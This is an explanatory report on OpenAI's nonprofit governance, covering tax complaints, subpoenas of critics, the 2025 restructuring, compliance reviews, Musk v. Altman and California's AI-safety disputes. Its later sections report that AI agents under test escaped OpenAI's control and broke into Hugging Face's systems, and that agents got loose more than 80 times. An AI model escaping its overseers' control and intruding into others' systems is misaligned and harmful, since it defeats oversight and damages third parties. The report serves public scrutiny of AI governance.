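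Elsewhere in the return, OpenAI wrote that, through its control of the for-profit companies, it had provided more than $15 million in "grants and Applicable Programming Interface credits". The credits pay for access to its models. OpenAI did not report how much of the total was credits or whether it valued them at the retail price, which could be far above what they cost to provide. If the total includes the nonprofit's own grants, more than $12 million came from somewhere else. The Midas Project therefore had reason to question the $15 million figure, but not to describe the nonprofit's $2.6 million as credits.

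Donating credits is legal, and the credits can be very useful to a school or charity. They are also a cheap way to win future customers, so it matters who pays for them. The nonprofit loses no money directly if the company gives them away, but if the nonprofit bought them from the company, charitable money would go to a business partly owned by private investors. For 2023, OpenAI answered "no" to questions about whether the nonprofit had bought assets or received services from related organisations, which is evidence against such purchases that year.

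A $100,000 cash grant from the nonprofit to Khan Academy, an education charity, raises a similar question on a small scale. The grant was for the use of Khan Academy's AI tutor, Khanmigo, in school districts. Khanmigo runs on OpenAI's technology, so some of the money could have come back to OpenAI as fees. The IRS would have a serious private-benefit case only if it found that such payments were substantial and that OpenAI chose grants for the business they brought in, and there is no sign of either in the return.

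### The argument over investors' profits

The April petitioners had made a broader tax argument than the Midas Project, whose claims concerned particular insiders. They argued that private investors had become the real beneficiaries of a charity. Citing press accounts of Microsoft's $10 billion investment, they wrote that Microsoft could take up to 75% of profits until it recovered its money, and then 49% until it reached a $92 billion cap. During the second stage, the nonprofit would receive only 2%.

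The *Petition for Attorney General Action* relies on cases in which courts looked past a nonprofit's formal powers. In *est of Hawaii*, the US Tax Court found that a nonprofit served mainly to subsidise the for-profit companies around it. In *Redlands Surgical Services*, the same court warned that private interests might control a charity's assets indirectly and gain more than incidental benefits.

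OpenAI's lawyers answered the petition on 15 May 2025, two months before the Midas Project complained to the IRS. They wrote that private benefits for employees and investors did not amount to inurement, and that charities often work with for-profit companies while keeping control of the mission. They also stressed that Microsoft had negotiated at arm's length, had no seat on the nonprofit's board, and had given up its nonvoting observer seat in July 2024.

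OpenAI's reply is strong on inurement, because if Microsoft had no real influence over the nonprofit, its profits were an outside investor's return. The petitioners blurred the distinction between insiders and outside investors by describing almost all investor profit as inurement. OpenAI's reply is less complete on private benefit, because even if Microsoft was an outsider, its gains would have to be incidental to the charitable work.

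The comparison with Mozilla has the same limit. The Mozilla Foundation fully owns its company, which earns money from partners such as Google, whereas OpenAI's investors had a direct claim on its profits. Mozilla is therefore a good precedent for a charity running a large company, but not for letting outsiders take most of the profits.

Independent scholars disagreed more about whether OpenAI was in trouble than about the law. Darryll Jones told Fortune in 2024 that profit and mission were compatible, and that this was probably one reason nobody had heard of the IRS or an attorney general challenging OpenAI. Jill Horwitz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, put more weight on conflicts between the two. She told Fortune (2024) that the charitable purpose must always take priority, and that the board, then regulators and the courts, must make sure it does.

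Horwitz had also studied the 2019 structure with Ellen Aprill and Rose Chan Loui. The petitioners quoted the three as finding it "painstakingly structured" to protect the nonprofit's tax-exempt status, but in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (2024) the three cautioned that this protection depended on how the directors carried out their duties. That seems the right test of OpenAI's defence, because the investors' large profits were much easier to justify as the cost of funding the mission if the board could overrule investors in practice.

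### The subpoenas

On 19 August 2025, a man came to Johnston's home with legal documents, according to The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. OpenAI was subpoenaing the Midas Project in its litigation with Musk. NBC News later counted at least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI and received subpoenas.

Johnston said OpenAI wanted to know about every former employee, congressional office and potential investor the Midas Project had spoken to, and what the group had told the former employees. He denied that Musk had funded the group and said he would have told OpenAI so if it had asked.

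Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas in October, after Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, described receiving one. Kwon wrote on X that Encode had supported Musk's side in court without fully disclosing its funders, and that OpenAI was entitled to ask. This reasonably explains the questions about Encode's money and its contacts with Musk, but it is a weaker explanation for subpoenaing groups that had taken no part in the case. It hardly explains why OpenAI needed to know what the Midas Project had told Congress.

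A request limited to Musk, his companies and their representatives could have covered any work he did through intermediaries, which OpenAI could argue a question about direct payments alone would miss. The broader demands threatened to expose former employees who had spoken to The Midas Project in confidence. The Midas Project had one employee to deal with the demands, while OpenAI had large law firms.

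Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, criticised the company on X. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great", said he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so, and warned against OpenAI becoming a frightening power instead of a virtuous one. Grinstein's article noted that Musk lost his case against Altman in 2026.

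## The October 2025 restructuring and its first year

OpenAI completed its restructuring in late October 2025, after California and Delaware agreed not to oppose it. The capped-profit company became OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. California's conditions are in a signed contract, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware's conditions are very similar, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the main ones.

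### Who controls the company

The nonprofit holds a special class of PBC shares called Class N. While it holds these shares, only its board can appoint the PBC's directors, and the board can also remove them. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or issue more Class N shares.

This control could still end, because the memorandum lets the nonprofit's board give up the Class N shares. The nonprofit must give California at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC or weaker Class N rights. That gives the attorney general time to go to court, but the attorney general cannot veto these changes.

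The most important new term is in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, which requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. A PBC's directors must normally balance the two.

On other matters, the usual balancing still applies, so a lot depends on what counts as "safety and security". According to the September 2026 review by Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets the phrase. The reviewers asked, for example, whether the Safety and Security Committee had any say in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

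That committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. It can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow the release. The memorandum also calls for a contract that in effect gives the committee the right to approve the PBC's safety and security actions. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a PBC director but can attend all PBC board meetings.

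Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the PBC's board, so OpenAI had a year to add a second. It also agreed that the PBC would publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and would provide free of charge the staff and services the nonprofit reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

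### What the Midas Project got

The Midas Project had asked OpenAI to keep putting its mission first, and the agreements require it to do so on safety and security issues. The Midas Project had also asked for stronger oversight, and California obtained the notice rights and public reports, along with regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders.

The group got less on conflicts of interest and nothing on the profit caps. OpenAI agreed that most PBC directors would be independent, meaning they are not employees and have no interest that could compromise their judgment. This definition is stricter than the one Altman gave Congress in 2023, which covered only OpenAI shares, but the PBC's own board decides which directors qualify.

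It is hard to say whether the Midas Project influenced any of this. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun her review in October 2024, eight months before the OpenAI Files came out, and several other groups wanted similar terms. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California civic groups, claims some of the credit. Two of its members wrote *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026).

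In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that safety "will be prioritized". Critics were less satisfied. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the result "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission", but also a substantial improvement on the first plan.

### Trading the caps for shares

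The nonprofit gave up its right to all profits above the caps in exchange for about 26% of the PBC, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. Whether that was a good trade depends mostly on how valuable OpenAI becomes.

If investors had put in $10 billion, all under a cap of 100 times their money, they would be entitled to the first $1 trillion of returns, and the nonprofit would get the rest. With shares, the nonprofit gets 26% of every dollar. If the total return is V trillion dollars, the nonprofit gets the same amount under both arrangements when V − 1 = 0.26V, so V is about 1.35.

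| Total return | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | About $350 billion | About $350 billion |
| $3 trillion | $2 trillion | $780 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The real break-even point could be much lower or higher. Later investors had lower caps, which would reduce it. If the cap in this example were 10 times, the nonprofit would start to collect at $100 billion, and the two arrangements would give it the same amount at about $135 billion. But investors had put in much more than $10 billion by 2025, which raises the break-even point. Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion by 2023.

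The example also leaves out the nonprofit's own capped stake in the old company, which could have paid it something before investors reached their caps. Under the new structure, the nonprofit has warrants that would give it more shares if the company does extremely well, but new investors can dilute its stake. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain calculated that if all of that money bought new shares, the nonprofit's stake fell to 22.3%, though its value rose to about $190 billion.

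Even with these complications, the nonprofit probably gave up a lot of money in the scenarios the caps were meant for, where OpenAI becomes enormously valuable. In return, it got wealth it can use sooner. In March 2026, the nonprofit said it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year.

Both states considered the deal's price. Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal but included none of the bank's figures in its announcement. California agreed not to object, relying on OpenAI's representation that the terms were financially fair or reasonable for the nonprofit.

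### The first year of compliance

The September 2026 review is the most detailed public check on the agreements. It was written by critics of OpenAI who work for Encode, one of the groups OpenAI subpoenaed, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. They didn't find a clear breach. Of 20 commitments, they rated five as compliant, three as "potentially noncompliant", and eight as "presumed compliant", mostly because OpenAI had published too little to check those eight.

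The first of the three is the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of its control and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test weeks earlier but advised that stopping it "was not required". This is good evidence of poor judgment but weaker evidence of a breach, because the rule is about what the PBC's directors consider, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether they discussed the test.

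The reviewers' second doubt was about the nonprofit's resources. They found no sign that it had any staff to help the Safety and Security Committee, whose members are all part-time directors. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the PBC "ensures safety". He described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization", although it is supposed to be able to stop the PBC from releasing a model.

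The third is the independence of the PBC's board. Altman was the only director who worked for OpenAI, but the reviewers counted six of the nonprofit's ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, and all six were also on the PBC's board. Two of them had joined in July 2026: David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs BNY. Both banks are OpenAI customers. It would be hard to show that these ties amount to a breach of contract, because the memorandum leaves the judgment to the PBC's board.

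The best evidence that the nonprofit has real power is Kolter's testimony from May 2026. He said that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that the company had not pushed back. The public doesn't know which models these were or how long the delays lasted, so it is hard to tell whether the committee has ever blocked something the company badly wanted to release.

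OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the nonprofit's board on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline for adding a second director who sits only on that board. He and Kolter are two of 11 directors, so they can't outvote the nine who sit on both boards.

The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published around the first anniversary of the agreements, called the appointment the "bare minimum". The critics appear to be the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, because the report card refers to a letter they sent Bonta in May 2026, and the coalition sent him one that month, according to a press release from the Economic Security Project. The Economic Security Project has also been a main funder of the Tech Oversight Project.

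The report card also accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission. This is misleading because it confuses OpenAI's mission statement with its legal mission. Fortune reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement. The legal mission is in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and the memorandum kept that text in force and gave the PBC the same mission. Delaware's summary of that mission still includes the "safe development and distribution" of AGI. The new wording may reflect OpenAI's priorities, but it did not change the directors' legal duties.

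The annual report seems to be late. OpenAI had not published one by early September 2026, and there was no public sign of one by early December. The memorandum sets no exact date, but "at least annually" most naturally means within a year of the restructuring, or by late October.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit could have produced a ruling on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of breaching a charitable trust and profiting from it. Both denied this. He wanted the court to remove both men, undo the for-profit company and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit.

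Musk's case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. After three weeks, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI CEO* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case on 18 May.

Musk had three years to sue, so the outcome depended on when that period began. He argued that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit company in 2019. The Daily Journal reported that the judge had twice refused to settle this question before trial because the facts were disputed.

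The verdict therefore did not decide the charity claims, as Fortune (2026) noted. On those claims, OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's $38 million in donations came without conditions, so there was no charitable trust for him to enforce. Even if that is right, the argument concerns Musk's gifts and would not release the nonprofit from the purposes in its own certificate. Musk's delay also does not bind the attorneys general, who were not parties to the case, and California had expressly reserved its rights in the memorandum.

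Musk's lawyer said he would appeal, though the judge suggested an appeal might be hard to win. No decision on an appeal was publicly known by early December 2026.

### Altman's investments

The trial added evidence on conflicts of interest. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, court filings showed that Altman held more than $2 billion in stakes across about nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. He had a stake worth about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion company that OpenAI was in talks to buy power from.

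The report card also cites OpenAI's $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, signed about two months after the agreements with the states. Altman, Brockman and the OpenAI director Adam D'Angelo all owned shares in Cerebras. According to Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*, EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to investigate the contract.

These disclosures make the Midas Project's 2025 tax complaint more serious, because they show that the sums are large and that at least one of the contracts is real. They still don't show an excess benefit. For Cerebras, the IRS would need evidence about the price, the three men's part in the decision and the size of their holdings. The Helion talks alone could not have produced an excess benefit.

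OpenAI has mainly defended itself against such claims by citing its conflict-of-interest policy. It has not published the details, so outsiders can't judge whether the policy would have kept Altman out of these deals.

The House Oversight Committee opened its inquiry into Altman's interests in May 2026. Ten state attorneys general also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine his dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public. Neither effort had led to a publicly known finding against him by early December.

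### California's AI safety law

The Midas Project spent much of 2026 on a different law, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). The act took effect in January and requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

The group first accused OpenAI of breaking the law in February, when the company released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without certain extra safeguards. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that its framework required those safeguards only for models that pose a high cyber risk and can also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model lacked that autonomy. It also admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", which makes a violation hard to prove.

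The group's September claim is stronger. In May, OpenAI had published a new document, the Frontier Governance Framework, for SB 53. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model in four areas, including loss of control, and to give it a risk tier from one to three in each area. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released three models without publishing any tiers. The last model was its flagship, GPT-6 Astra.

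OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had tested the models under its Preparedness Framework, an older document that it called the foundation of its approach. But according to the Midas Project, that framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately, in which case the dispute would be about whether it had to publish them.

The law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a court counted each release as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million, a trivial amount for a company worth hundreds of billions. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and no such case was publicly known by early December 2026.

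### The state's lawsuit

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. He relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, so the case may not settle the Midas Project's claim about risk tiers. It also isn't a suit for breach of the memorandum.

California Attorney General Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and obstructed his investigation. The state says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

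OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and strengthened its safeguards. Other labs have had similar incidents, but that doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions.

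Bonta wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. He is also seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, so the total would depend on how the court counts violations. The defendants are the PBC and the nonprofit, so some of the penalties could come out of the charitable assets that Bonta's office is supposed to protect. In December 2026, the case was at an early stage and no court had ruled on the allegations.
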